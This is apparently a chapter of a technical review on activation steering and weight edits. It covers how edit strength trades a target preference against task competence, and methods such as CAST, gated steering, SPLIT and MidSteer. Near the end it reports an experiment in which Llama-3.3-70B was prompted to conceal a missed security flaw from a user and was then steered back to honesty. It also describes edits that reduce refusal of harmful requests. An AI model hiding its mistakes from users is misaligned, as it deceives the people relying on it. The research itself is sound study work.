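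The experiments used statements expressing psychopathy, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a collection of steering targets. As described earlier, preference changed nearly linearly with edit strength at first and then levelled off. Competence usually peaked at a strength near zero, fell as the edit grew in either direction, and eventually levelled off. Each curve looked much the same for steering vectors, LoRA updates and local weight changes.

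### The off-manifold explanation

In Xu and colleagues' explanation of both curves, the hidden states that a model produces on ordinary text fill only a small part of the available space. They lie on or near a manifold, such as a curved surface inside a larger space. The later layers learned to process states from this region, so they may handle states outside it badly.

Small edits can have little effect on general capability because they keep hidden states close to the ones the model ordinarily produces. For example, suppose ordinary hidden states have two entries and always lie on a circle of radius 1. Adding (0, 0.1) to the state (1, 0) gives (1, 0.1), which is only 0.005 from the circle. Adding (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 0.41 from it. The second edit is ten times as long but ends up about 80 times as far from the circle, because the edit follows a straight line while the circle curves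 away from it.

The paper's model of steering represents this damage with a validity factor, D, between 0 and 1. D measures how reliably the remaining layers can process the edited state, averaged over inputs that the language model normally handles well. It is close to 1 near the manifold and falls as the edit moves the state away. Three numbers describe its shape on each side of zero steering strength: the strength at which D is highest, the scale over which it falls, and how quickly it keeps falling at large strengths.

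The two curves are then

preference log-odds = (aα + c)D + b

competence log-odds = kD + b′.

Here a is the effect of one unit of strength, which the earlier derivation wrote as w·v, and c is the contribution of the unedited hidden state, w·h. The constants b and b′ cover everything else, and k is the part of competence that depends on a valid hidden state. When D is 1, the preference equation is the straight line derived earlier for small edits. The competence equation has no separate term for α, because Xu and colleagues assume that a preference vector does not point along the direction that represents competence. (Their equation for the preference probability seems to have the opposite sign, but only because their appendix writes the logistic function as 1/(1 + e^η) instead of 1/(1 + e^−η).)

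In this example with invented numbers, D = 1/(1 + α²/4), the preference log-odds are (1.5α − 1)D, and the competence log-odds are 4D − 1.

| Strength α | Validity D | Preference log-odds | Preference for the target | Competence log-odds | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 27% | 3.00 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 73% | 1.00 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 75% | 0.23 | 56% |
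| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 73% | −0.20 | 45% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 66% | −0.76 | 32% |

Strengths of 2 and 4 both give a 73% preference for the target, but competence is 73% at a strength of 2 and 45% at 4. A developer who looked only at the preference column would have no reason to avoid a strength of 4. Without the validity factor, preference at that strength would be 99%. The first unit of strength raises preference by 33 points and lowers competence by 5, while the third raises preference by 2 points and lowers competence by 17.

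In this example, the preference eventually falls back because D shrinks faster than α grows. If D shrank in proportion to 1/α, the product αD would settle at a constant and the preference would level off. That is closer to the pattern Xu and colleagues describe.

In some of the experiments, a slight edit in one direction raised competence above that of the unedited model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unedited state may lie slightly off the manifold, so a small edit can bring it closer.

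### How well the curves fit

The equations fit the measurements closely. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average. Across two models, three datasets and seven training methods, 36 of the 42 preference curves had an R² of at least 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83. All 42 competence curves had an R² of at least 0.96.

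A harder test is to fit the curve on one set of examples and use it, unchanged, to predict the results on another. R² can then be negative, meaning the curve predicts worse than a flat line. The table shows how many curves fell in each R² range when Xu and colleagues ran this test.

| Result on new examples | Steering vectors (18 curves) | LoRA and local weight changes (24 curves) |
|---|---|---|
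| Preference, R² of 0.9 or more | 8 | 13 |
| Preference, R² below 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Competence, R² of 0.9 or more | 17 | 18 |
| Competence, R² below 0 | 0 | 3 |

For steering vectors, the competence curve transferred almost perfectly, and the preference curve usually transferred moderately well. For weight changes, the preference curve often failed to transfer. Seven of the eight failures were on AxBench concepts, which had only 64 training examples and 8 test examples each. The effect of a weight change depends on the input, so the weight changes may have fit details of the training answers that the test answers did not share.

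When the researchers refitted the curves on the test examples, most fitted well again. The general shape therefore seems to recur, while the constants vary with the examples. A developer can expect the preference to level off and competence to fall as the edit gets stronger, but has to measure the edit on the intended kind of input to learn at what strength this happens.

### Why a good fit does not prove the explanation

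The equations can fit many smooth curves because a preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers: a, b, c, and three for the shape of D on each side of zero. The notation also gives preference and competence separate versions of D. If leaving the manifold causes both the bend in the preference curve and the fall in the competence curve, a D fitted to competence alone should predict where the preference curve bends. Checking that prediction would test the explanation more strictly than fitting each curve separately.

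Other mechanisms could also flatten the preference curve. In the earlier toy example, which had no manifold, normalisation alone flattened it. Xu and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations.

The fits also estimate D from the model's answers rather than from the position of its hidden states. A direct test would compare two edits of equal length that leave the states at different distances from ordinary ones. The edit that leaves them farther away should do more damage if the off-manifold explanation is right, but both should do about the same damage if length is what matters.

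"Competence" in these curves is also much narrower than general capability. It is the probability of two particular answers, and this has several consequences:

- A good review in different words counts as a failure. An edit that makes the model write longer reviews of equal quality would lower the score.
- The probability of any exact text is tiny. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, however competent the model is. Only changes in the score are informative.
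- To reduce the effect of length, Xu and colleagues optionally average the loss over tokens. The results are no longer probabilities of separate events, so they can add up to more than 1. Two values of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1.1, and the competence log-odds is then undefined.
- The score covers only the prompt at hand. An edit could keep the probability of both restaurant reviews intact while ruining the model's arithmetic.

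The curves are good evidence that strong edits push a model away from sensible answers to the same prompt. Other costs need broader tests.

### Relevance, fluency and accuracy

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured eleven side effects of 23 methods for bringing a given concept into a model's answers. The methods included prompting and fine-tuning as well as edits. They used 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For most methods with an adjustable strength, side effects grew as the method became more effective.

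GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. To choose a strength for each method, the researchers took the harmonic mean of the three scores:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. An edit that achieves its target by destroying the answer is therefore penalised, but a clearer concept can still offset some loss of relevance.

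The table shows results for some methods, each at its chosen strength, on 50 concepts with the smaller model and English instructions. SSV is a single vector trained to make example responses more likely, and RePS is an edit trained by preference optimisation. A-PSR edits every layer and adjusts its strength at each token.

| Method | Rise in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
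| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| SSV | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Fluency is a poor guide to the total loss in capability. LoReFT barely affected fluency but lowered relevance by 0.42 points, so the model still wrote good English but answered the question less well. Difference of means had the worst tradeoff, losing more in relevance and fluency combined than it gained in the target.

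The figures probably overstate the loss of capability from a typical preference edit, for two reasons. First, the concepts were often unrelated to the instructions, and the example responses came from a prompt that asked for the concept even at the expense of coherence. Some loss of relevance is therefore part of the task, whereas an edit for politeness would not require the model to change the subject. Second, Yang and colleagues made every single-layer edit at layer 20 of 26, or 77% of the way through the model, and most of the layer sweeps described earlier found that edits work best well before that point. LoReFT, A-PSR and LoRA acted on several layers, so they depended less on the choice of layer.

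The judge's ratings are also imperfect. In an earlier check of the same scoring method, they correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 correlation between two people's ratings. This is acceptable for averages over many replies but not for judging a single reply.

Besides relevance and fluency, the eleven measures include general knowledge, language understanding, easy maths problems, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The researchers expressed each change as a share of the measure's range and averaged them:

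composite cost = (sum of the eleven losses) / 11.

At its chosen strength, A-PSR had a composite capability loss of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger. That could reflect a modest loss on every measure or severe losses on a few. If four measures accounted equally for the whole 0.12, each would have lost a third of its range. A gain on one measure can also offset a loss on another. The composite is useful for comparing methods, but a developer whose product has to do arithmetic also needs the arithmetic score.

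The methods ranked differently on different measures, more so on the smaller model. The clearest case was refusal of harmless requests, where a method's rank had little or even negative correlation with its rank on most other measures. A method that preserves knowledge and fluency may therefore still make a model refuse ordinary questions.

Some weak edits improved scores they did not target. On the smaller model, Yang and colleagues found that adding certain vectors at low strength raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Reversing the vectors removed the gain or lowered accuracy below that of the unedited model. They conclude that the concept itself interacts with the ability being tested, since a general effect of small disturbances would not depend on the sign. The off-manifold account can also explain this result if a small push in one direction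 happens to bring the hidden state closer to the manifold. In that case, the more valid hidden state should improve performance across tasks quite generally, whereas a concept that helps with one subject need not help with all of them.

### Changes in other behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) studied how editing one of a model's behaviours affects the others. They edited Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse fewer harmful requests, make fewer unsupported claims, or show less social bias. They then tested each edited model on up to 18 datasets, which also cover reasoning, flattery, moral judgment and political views.

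They measure success on the target as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. For one dataset,

effectiveness = (score with the edit − original score) / (1 − original score).

An increase from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. Side effects, which they call entanglement, are the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (score with the edit − original score)²).

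Suppose the scores on three other datasets change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The entanglement is √(0.0025/3), or about 0.03, although the average change is close to zero. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. It also counts improvements as side effects, which is reasonable if the goal is to change only one behaviour.

Reasoning was hardly affected, with an average entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as flattery and trying to prolong a conversation, and on moral and political judgments. For these, entanglement was more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models.

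Individual changes were much larger than these averages. Some edits worsened a social behaviour by as much as 76%, and edits against refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Edits against unsupported claims shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. A developer would be unlikely to test for such a shift, because reducing unsupported claims has no obvious connection to politics.

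The side effects also depended on how the researchers computed the vector. In Llama, vectors from principal component analysis and Contrastive Activation Addition both reduced claims that had no source. The principal component analysis vector also reduced claims that contradicted a supplied text, while the Contrastive Activation Addition vector increased them.

Siu and colleagues offer superposition as a possible cause, but stress that they have not tested this explanation. On this hypothesis, a model represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose flattery has the direction (1, 0) and agreement with a user's politics has the direction (0.3, 0.95). An edit of (2, 0) raises flattery by 2 and political agreement by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

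If overlap between directions is part of the cause, some side effects should appear even when the hidden state stays on the manifold. In the overlap example, the unwanted change is proportional to the strength of the edit, whereas in the circle example the distance from the manifold grew with roughly the square of the strength. The side effects of weak edits would then mostly be changes in other behaviours, while strong edits would also make the model incoherent. This would match the findings of Siu and colleagues, but no experiment described here separates the two effects.

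### Why the studies disagree about capability

Reasoning scores barely changed in one study, while side effects increased steadily with edit strength in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from which edits each study allowed.

Siu and colleagues discarded any edit that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1, which is about the same as raising one of two equally likely tokens from 50% to 71%. When they removed this filter, edits against refusal and unsupported claims became more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. The finding that reasoning survives therefore applies to edits already selected for having little effect on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues used no such filter and increased the strength until the effect on the target peaked or they reached the end of their range.

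The edits also worked differently, since two of the five methods that Siu and colleagues tested delete the part of the hidden state along a direction instead of adding a vector. If v = (1, 0) and the hidden state is (0.1, 2), deleting the part along v gives (0, 2), a tiny change, while adding 3v gives (3.1, 2). Deletion does little when the feature is barely active, as the refusal feature presumably is during a science question. Adding a fixed vector changes the hidden state by the same amount whatever the question.

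The measured loss in capability also depends on the test's format. The reasoning tests are mostly multiple choice, so the model has to get only a few tokens right. An edit has many more chances to cause a mistake in a written solution. Suppose an edit raises the chance of a fatal error from 0.1% to 0.5% per token. The chance of getting a one-token answer right hardly changes, but the chance of writing 200 tokens without a fatal error falls from 82% to 37%. Yang and colleagues included written maths solutions of up to 1,024 tokens, though only for the easiest level of problem.

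Steering strengths from different studies can't be compared unless the length of each steering vector is known. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering scales below 50 changed behaviour while preserving capabilities, and stronger edits reduced capabilities by increasing amounts. This pattern agrees with the curves above, but 50 is not a general limit. Siu and colleagues tested no strength above 3, and Yang and colleagues tested strengths up to 5 for some methods and up to 200 for another.

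Averages can also hide failures that matter in practice. An average loss of one point on a maths test could mean that the model became slightly worse at every kind of problem, or that it can no longer solve one kind at all, and researchers need the results for individual questions to know which. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues that steering research should aim for methods that preserve capability, stay stable when inputs change and avoid worst-case failures, as well as for stronger effects.

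### Build-up over a conversation

Most of these tests evaluate a single reply. In a conversation, an edit of constant strength could affect later replies more than earlier ones.

A chat model normally stores the keys and values it computed in earlier turns. *FlowKV* (2025) describes how the model adds those for the new question and its own reply at each turn. The effects of an edit made during the first reply therefore stay stored, as they did in the earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B. The edit then affects the second reply both directly and through the edited states kept from the first.

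The edit's effect could grow over a conversation. Suppose the edit at the current token adds 1 to the preference log-odds, and attention to earlier edited tokens adds 0.5 × f, where f is the share of attention that falls on them. At the start of the first reply, f is 0 and the total is 1. Late in a long conversation, f might be 0.8 and the total 1.4. Under these assumptions, the total can't exceed 1.5 however many edited tokens the model has stored, because f can't exceed 1.

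Even limited growth can reduce competence substantially near the bend in the curves. In the invented example above, a developer might choose a strength of 2, where preference and competence are both 73%. If the build-up made the edit act like one of strength 2.8, preference would rise only to 75%, while competence would fall to 59%. The model would behave well at first and get worse as the conversation went on.

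An edit can also act through the text itself, because each reply that shows the edited preference stays in the conversation and can serve as an example for the next one. The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to examples in a prompt gives a rough estimate of this effect. With the same illustrative constants as before (b = −4, and evidence of 0.8√N from N examples), suppose an edit adds 4 to the log-odds of a persona. The first reply then has a 50% chance of being in character. The probability rises to 83% after 4 replies in character and 96% after 16. This is an extrapolation, because Bigelow and colleagues tested examples they had written into the prompt, not a model's own earlier replies.

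*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) says that editing continuously while a model writes can make its output unstable, and proposes a single edit to the stored keys and values instead. The competence curves don't show how serious this problem is over several turns. Xu and colleagues list complex multi-turn reasoning among the uses their experiments leave largely unexplored, and Yang and colleagues scored relevance and fluency on replies of at most 128 tokens to a single instruction.

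To measure how much an edit's effect builds up over a long conversation, a researcher could run one with the edit active and test the model's accuracy after each turn. She could then feed the same text to the model again, computing the stored states for the earlier turns without the edit, and repeat the test. Because the text would be identical, any difference between the two runs would come from the edited states. If accuracy still fell in the second run, a third run on an ordinary conversation of the same length would show how much of the fall was due to the text the model wrote under the edit and how much to length alone.

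## Can the cost be reduced?

When a preference should apply only to some inputs, researchers can limit the damage from an edit by keeping it off, or nearly off, on ordinary text. The model then keeps most of its abilities on that text. In the best-controlled comparison, this approach lowered toxicity further for about the same loss of accuracy. It is less clear whether any method reduces the damage to the answers that the edit does change.

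### What a fair comparison needs

Any edit does less harm when it is weaker, so a new method can appear less harmful than an old one even if lowering the old method's α would work just as well. A fair test therefore compares capability at the same change in preference, or the change in preference at the same loss of capability. The most informative test varies the strength of each method and plots capability against change in preference. Changing a method's strength only moves along its curve, so a new method is better only if its curve is higher.

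### Switching the edit on only for some prompts

In 2024, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which adds a steering vector only if the prompt meets a condition. They compute a second vector, c, from prompts that should trigger the edit and prompts that should not. The edit is

h′ = h + f·αv,

where f is either 1 or 0, depending on how closely the hidden state lines up with c. To measure this, they project h onto c and take the cosine similarity between h and its projection. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. If the rule is to edit above 0.5, f is 1. (In practice, they also pass the projection through a function that compresses large values.) The check runs once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the edit applies to every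 token the model then writes.

A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold, and whether to edit when the similarity is above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the chosen rule was to edit when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. Thresholds do not carry over between models. Useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes and between 0.4 and 0.6 in another model, Zephyr.

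Lee and colleagues used CAST to make seven chat models refuse harmful requests, and tested each on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows their results averaged over the seven models.

| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 2% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 93% | 85% |
| Refusal vector under the condition | 84% | 4% |

The condition reduced refusals of harmful requests by 9 points and prevented nearly all refusals of harmless ones. A weaker unconditional edit would probably not have done as well. The unconditional edit had a comparatively modest effect on Danube 3, which refused 77% of harmful requests and 46% of harmless ones. With the condition, it refused 70% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones.

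The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. The result mainly shows that the condition separates two familiar kinds of text. A harmless question about a dangerous subject, such as how to store bleach safely, is a harder case.

How much a conditional edit reduces the average loss in accuracy also depends on how often its condition holds. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 10 points wherever it is active, and it is active on 4% of ordinary prompts. The average loss is 0.4 points, but the affected prompts still lose 10. That loss matters little if the edit makes the model refuse, because refusing requires almost no competence. But if a developer wants the model to use less slang in every reply, the edit is always active and the condition does not reduce the loss.

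### Scaling the edit at each token

A single yes-or-no check can't respond to a conversation that turns toxic halfway through a reply. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a gate, g, that varies continuously between 0 and 1 at every token and every edited layer. For an added vector, the edit becomes

h′ = h + g(h)·αv, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

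The gate is a logistic probe that distinguishes unwanted text from neutral text. If it outputs 0.9 for a word in an insult and 0.05 for a word in a recipe, the model receives 90% of the edit at the word in the insult and 5% at the word in the recipe. The same gate can control other kinds of edit by mixing the edited and original hidden states in proportions g and 1 − g, where g is the gate's output.

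The researchers trained each gate on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. To limit overfitting, they first reduced the hidden states to five principal components. They also averaged the states over each sentence, because they had no labels for which words made a sentence toxic.

They combined the gate with three existing edits in three models. The edits were Contrastive Activation Addition, Inference-Time Intervention and LinEAS, which rescales and shifts hidden states and trains the changes at all layers together. They measured the toxicity of each model's replies, its accuracy on MMLU, and its perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

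This study meets the standard for a fair comparison because the researchers varied the strength of every edit and compared the resulting curves. They report that, at the same level of toxicity, the gated edits left the model with higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity than the ungated ones did.

They also give results for settings that raise perplexity by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. For each method, they chose the setting within these limits that gave the lowest toxicity. The table gives percentages for some of the methods.

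| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, toxicity | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5 | 60.8 | 18.5 | 53.1 | 29.4 | 74.2 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7 | 60.0 | 4.5 | 51.8 | 14.2 | 73.1 |
| The same, with the gate | 8.6 | 59.8 | 3.5 | 51.8 | 9.8 | 73.0 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 59.2 | 6.5 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 73.6 |
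| The same, with the gate | 4.0 | 59.5 | 2.3 | 51.6 | 12.8 | 73.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 59.1 | 14.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 74.3 |

Adding the gate lowered toxicity by 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and edit, and it changed MMLU accuracy by less than 0.7 points in either direction.

The comparison with CAST is less decisive. In Qwen2.5-7B, gated Contrastive Activation Addition left less toxicity than CAST (9.8% against 11.1%) but had lower MMLU accuracy (73.0% against 74.3%). CAST's accuracy was no lower than the unedited model's, so a developer who cared most about accuracy could reasonably prefer it. In Gemma, CAST reduced accuracy by much less than the permitted amount, so its weaker effect on toxicity is hard to compare with the effects of the other methods.

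Few MMLU questions or Wikipedia sentences resemble toxic text, so these tests measure capability where the gate should be nearly closed. In another experiment, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Given a story about an old man with two sons, the ungated edits made the model switch to computer code or an ancient Chinese text, while the gated versions continued the story. But on a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, where the gate opens, gated Contrastive Activation Addition avoided bananas but produced nonsense, with "He lives in the file" followed by fragments of a file name.

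The gated edits in this example were twice as strong as the ungated ones, which explains part of the damage. The researchers see being able to use stronger edits as an advantage, because the gate protects unrelated text. Clumsy replies may be acceptable when the goal is to reduce toxicity, but they would be a poor result when the goal is to change a preference about tone, because the edited replies are the ones the developer wants to improve.

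Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained the gate and the edit together. The training loss then includes a penalty for changing neutral text, which is the average of

|edited state − original state|²

over the neutral sentences. Without this penalty, training has no reason to close the gate and produces values close to 1 everywhere. Joint training with LinEAS reduced toxicity in Gemma to 0.9% or 1.6%, depending on the form of the gate, within the same limit on cost. In Qwen2.5-7B it did no better than a gate trained separately.

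### Training the edit to keep both answers likely

The two methods above control when an edit acts. Xu and colleagues instead tried to find a better edit, using a training objective called SPLIT that builds on their separation of preference from task competence.

Let L₊ be −log P(praise) and L₋ be −log P(complaint) for the restaurant review. The objective is

loss = λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ × max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊)).

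The first two terms are ordinary language-modelling losses on the two answers, which penalise the edit for making either answer improbable. The difference L₋ − L₊ is the preference log-odds, so the last term penalises the edit only while the log-odds are below a target, θ. The constants λ₊, λ₋ and γ set the weight of each term.

The three invented cases below illustrate the loss when θ is 2 and every weight is 1. The first two use the probabilities from the previous section.

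| Case | P(praise) | P(complaint) | Preference log-odds | Competence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| Strong edit | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 | 0.32 | 5.12 |
| Balanced edit | 0.53 | 0.07 | 2.02 | 0.60 | 3.29 |

An objective that rewarded only the log-odds would score the strong edit highest. SPLIT scores it below no edit and gives the highest score to the balanced edit, which moves probability from the complaint to the praise without reducing competence.

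Xu and colleagues compared SPLIT with other training objectives on ten AxBench concepts. RePS, the preference-optimisation method from the previous section, was usually the closest competitor. The combined score is again the harmonic mean of a judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency.

| Model and form of edit | Concept, RePS | Concept, SPLIT | Combined, RePS | Combined, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
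| Gemma-2-9B, local weights | 1.775 | 1.850 | 1.636 | 1.623 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 1.738 | 1.775 | 1.653 | 1.641 |
| Gemma-2-9B, steering vector | 1.700 | 1.850 | 1.555 | 1.648 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, local weights | 1.688 | 1.700 | 1.416 | 1.433 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA | 1.488 | 1.738 | 1.401 | 1.636 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, steering vector | 1.738 | 1.813 | 1.641 | 1.650 |

With SPLIT, the model expressed the concept more clearly in all six cases, but the combined score was higher in only four. In Gemma, RePS scored slightly higher for local weight changes (1.6362 against 1.6225) and for LoRA (1.6525 against 1.6412). With eight test examples for each of ten concepts, a gap this size amounts to a total of about one point across 80 replies, so it could easily be chance. The same is true of SPLIT's lead for steering vectors in Qwen. SPLIT's gains for steering vectors in Gemma and LoRA in Qwen are larger.

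In the two cases where SPLIT raised the concept score but not the combined score, strengthening the preference probably reduced relevance or fluency. SPLIT was meant to lessen this usual tradeoff.

The comparison uses one setting for each method, and the combined score includes the preference itself, so a higher score can reflect a stronger preference, a smaller loss of competence, or both. Xu and colleagues designed SPLIT to extend the range of strengths over which preference rises before competence falls, but the published scores do not show whether it does. They could test this by drawing the same curves for SPLIT as for the other methods and comparing competence at equal preference log-odds.

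### Making the smallest change that replaces one concept with another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to look for the smallest change to the hidden states that replaces a source concept, such as toxicity, with a target concept, such as helpfulness.

The edit is affine, meaning that it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant:

h′ = Ah + b.

Among all choices of A and b, MidSteer picks the one with the smallest average value of |h′ − h|² that satisfies

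Cov(h′, source) = Cov(h, target).

The covariance describes how the hidden state varies with the presence of a concept. The condition therefore requires the edited states to vary with the source concept as the original states vary with the target concept.

This problem has an exact solution. It is simplest when the hidden states have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. With strength α, it is then

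h′ = h + α × (s₁·h / |s₁|²) × (s₂ − s₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the covariances of the hidden state with the source and the target.

Suppose s₁ = (1, 0), s₂ = (0, 1) and α = 1. The state (2, 3) contains 2 units of the source, which the edit moves to the target, giving (0, 5). The state (0, 3) contains none of the source, so the edit leaves it unchanged. Adding a fixed vector of (−2, 2) would have the same effect on the first state but also move the second to (−2, 5). MidSteer's strength therefore varies with the input even without a separate gate.

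Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and their entries are correlated, so the full formula rescales the states first and reverses the rescaling afterwards. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples to estimate how the states vary overall and 1,000 to estimate how they relate to the concepts. Developers can build the edit into the model's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

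An older way to switch concepts is to reflect the hidden state, reversing its component along a steering vector. But a reflection switches the concepts in both directions. When the researchers used one to change horses to motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, it also changed motorcycles to horses. On prompts for motorcycles, the measured presence of a motorcycle fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with the reflection but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

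For language, they tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares MidSteer with ordinary reflection and with LEACE-Switch, a version of reflection that corrects for uneven variation. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Method and strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts (0–10) | Similarity to unedited answers |
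|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| Reflection, 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 | 0.92 |
| Reflection, 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| LEACE-Switch, 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 8.47 | 0.97 |
| LEACE-Switch, 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 | 0.94 |

LEACE-Switch at a strength of 5 and MidSteer at a strength of 3 had equal side effects as measured by similarity (0.95 for both), but toxicity fell by 0.025 with LEACE-Switch and by 0.062 with MidSteer. MidSteer also had the better balance across strengths when switching between concrete concepts, such as dogs and cats. These results are evidence that MidSteer offers a better trade-off, at least compared with reflections.

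The last column is weaker evidence that MidSteer preserves capability. It uses MMLU questions, but it measures how closely the edited model's wording matches the unedited model's, not whether the answers are correct. A solution with one wrong digit could therefore score higher than a correct solution in different words.

The comparison also omits the ordinary steering vector, h + αv. The "vanilla" method subtracts a multiple of each state's own component along v, which behaves differently from adding the same vector to every state. MidSteer removed some toxicity, but the helpfulness score never rose above the unedited model's 0.117, even though helpfulness was the stated target.

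The edit is mathematically guaranteed to minimise the average distance that hidden states move. This does not guarantee minimal side effects, because a short move can still do harm if later layers are sensitive to it.

### Editing only the tokens that need it

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested selective edits on longer answers and conversations. In a system prompt, they told Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and instructed it to conceal the mistake from the affected user. They then tried to restore honesty by editing the model's hidden states.

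They trained a logistic probe on honest and dishonest replies to 50 such scenarios. The probe gives a direction u, with length 1, and a boundary m between the two groups. For each token, they calculate its position along the direction, ρ = h·u. If ρ is at or above the boundary, both of their methods leave the token alone. Otherwise, one method moves it to a fixed target, s, and the other moves it across the boundary as if in a mirror:

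target edit: h′ = h + (s − ρ)u

mirror edit: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u.

The table shows the positions of three tokens after each edit when m = 1, s = 5 and α = 1. It also includes a uniform edit that adds 4 to every token.

| Position before | Uniform edit | Target edit | Mirror edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The methods differ most on the second token, which is just below the boundary. The target edit moves it by 4.1 and the mirror edit moves it by 0.2.

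For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that most improved honesty while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its level under an honest prompt. A judge rated honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. The researchers measured capability with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the edited and unedited models' answers to ordinary requests, and a win rate of 50% means no loss.

| Edit | Honesty | Coherence | AlpacaEval win rate |
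|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the honest prompt | 93 | 95 | n/a |
| None, with the dishonest prompt | 24 | 94 | n/a |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 9% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | about 9% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | about 42% |

The uniform and target edits restored nearly the same amount of honesty, and both severely damaged ordinary answers, so skipping some tokens was not enough to reduce the damage. Herbster and colleagues found that many tokens in ordinary requests lie near or below the honesty boundary in Llama, so the target edit moves them all the way to s. At the chosen strength, s was 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. That would put the edited states far from ordinary ones, which fits the off-manifold explanation.

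The mirror edit kept much more capability, but it also restored 13 points less honesty than the uniform edit, so part of its advantage could come from being weaker. The gap in honesty was smaller on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie about facts they know. The uniform edit raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 77.1%, and the mirror edit raised it to 75.5%. If those runs used the same settings as the AlpacaEval test, the mirror edit achieved nearly the same honesty while losing much less capability. Plotting win rate against honesty at every strength would show whether the mirror edit keeps more capability at the same level of honesty.

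Like fluency in the previous section, coherence was a poor guide to this loss, since all three edits scored about the same for it.

In a second experiment, the edits restored compassion to a model instructed to be dismissive. The target edit preserved capability here too. When the researchers edited only the tokens of the reply, all three methods scored 62 for compassion, which allows a comparison of coherence at equal preference change. Coherence was almost identical, at 93 for the uniform edit and 94 for the other two.

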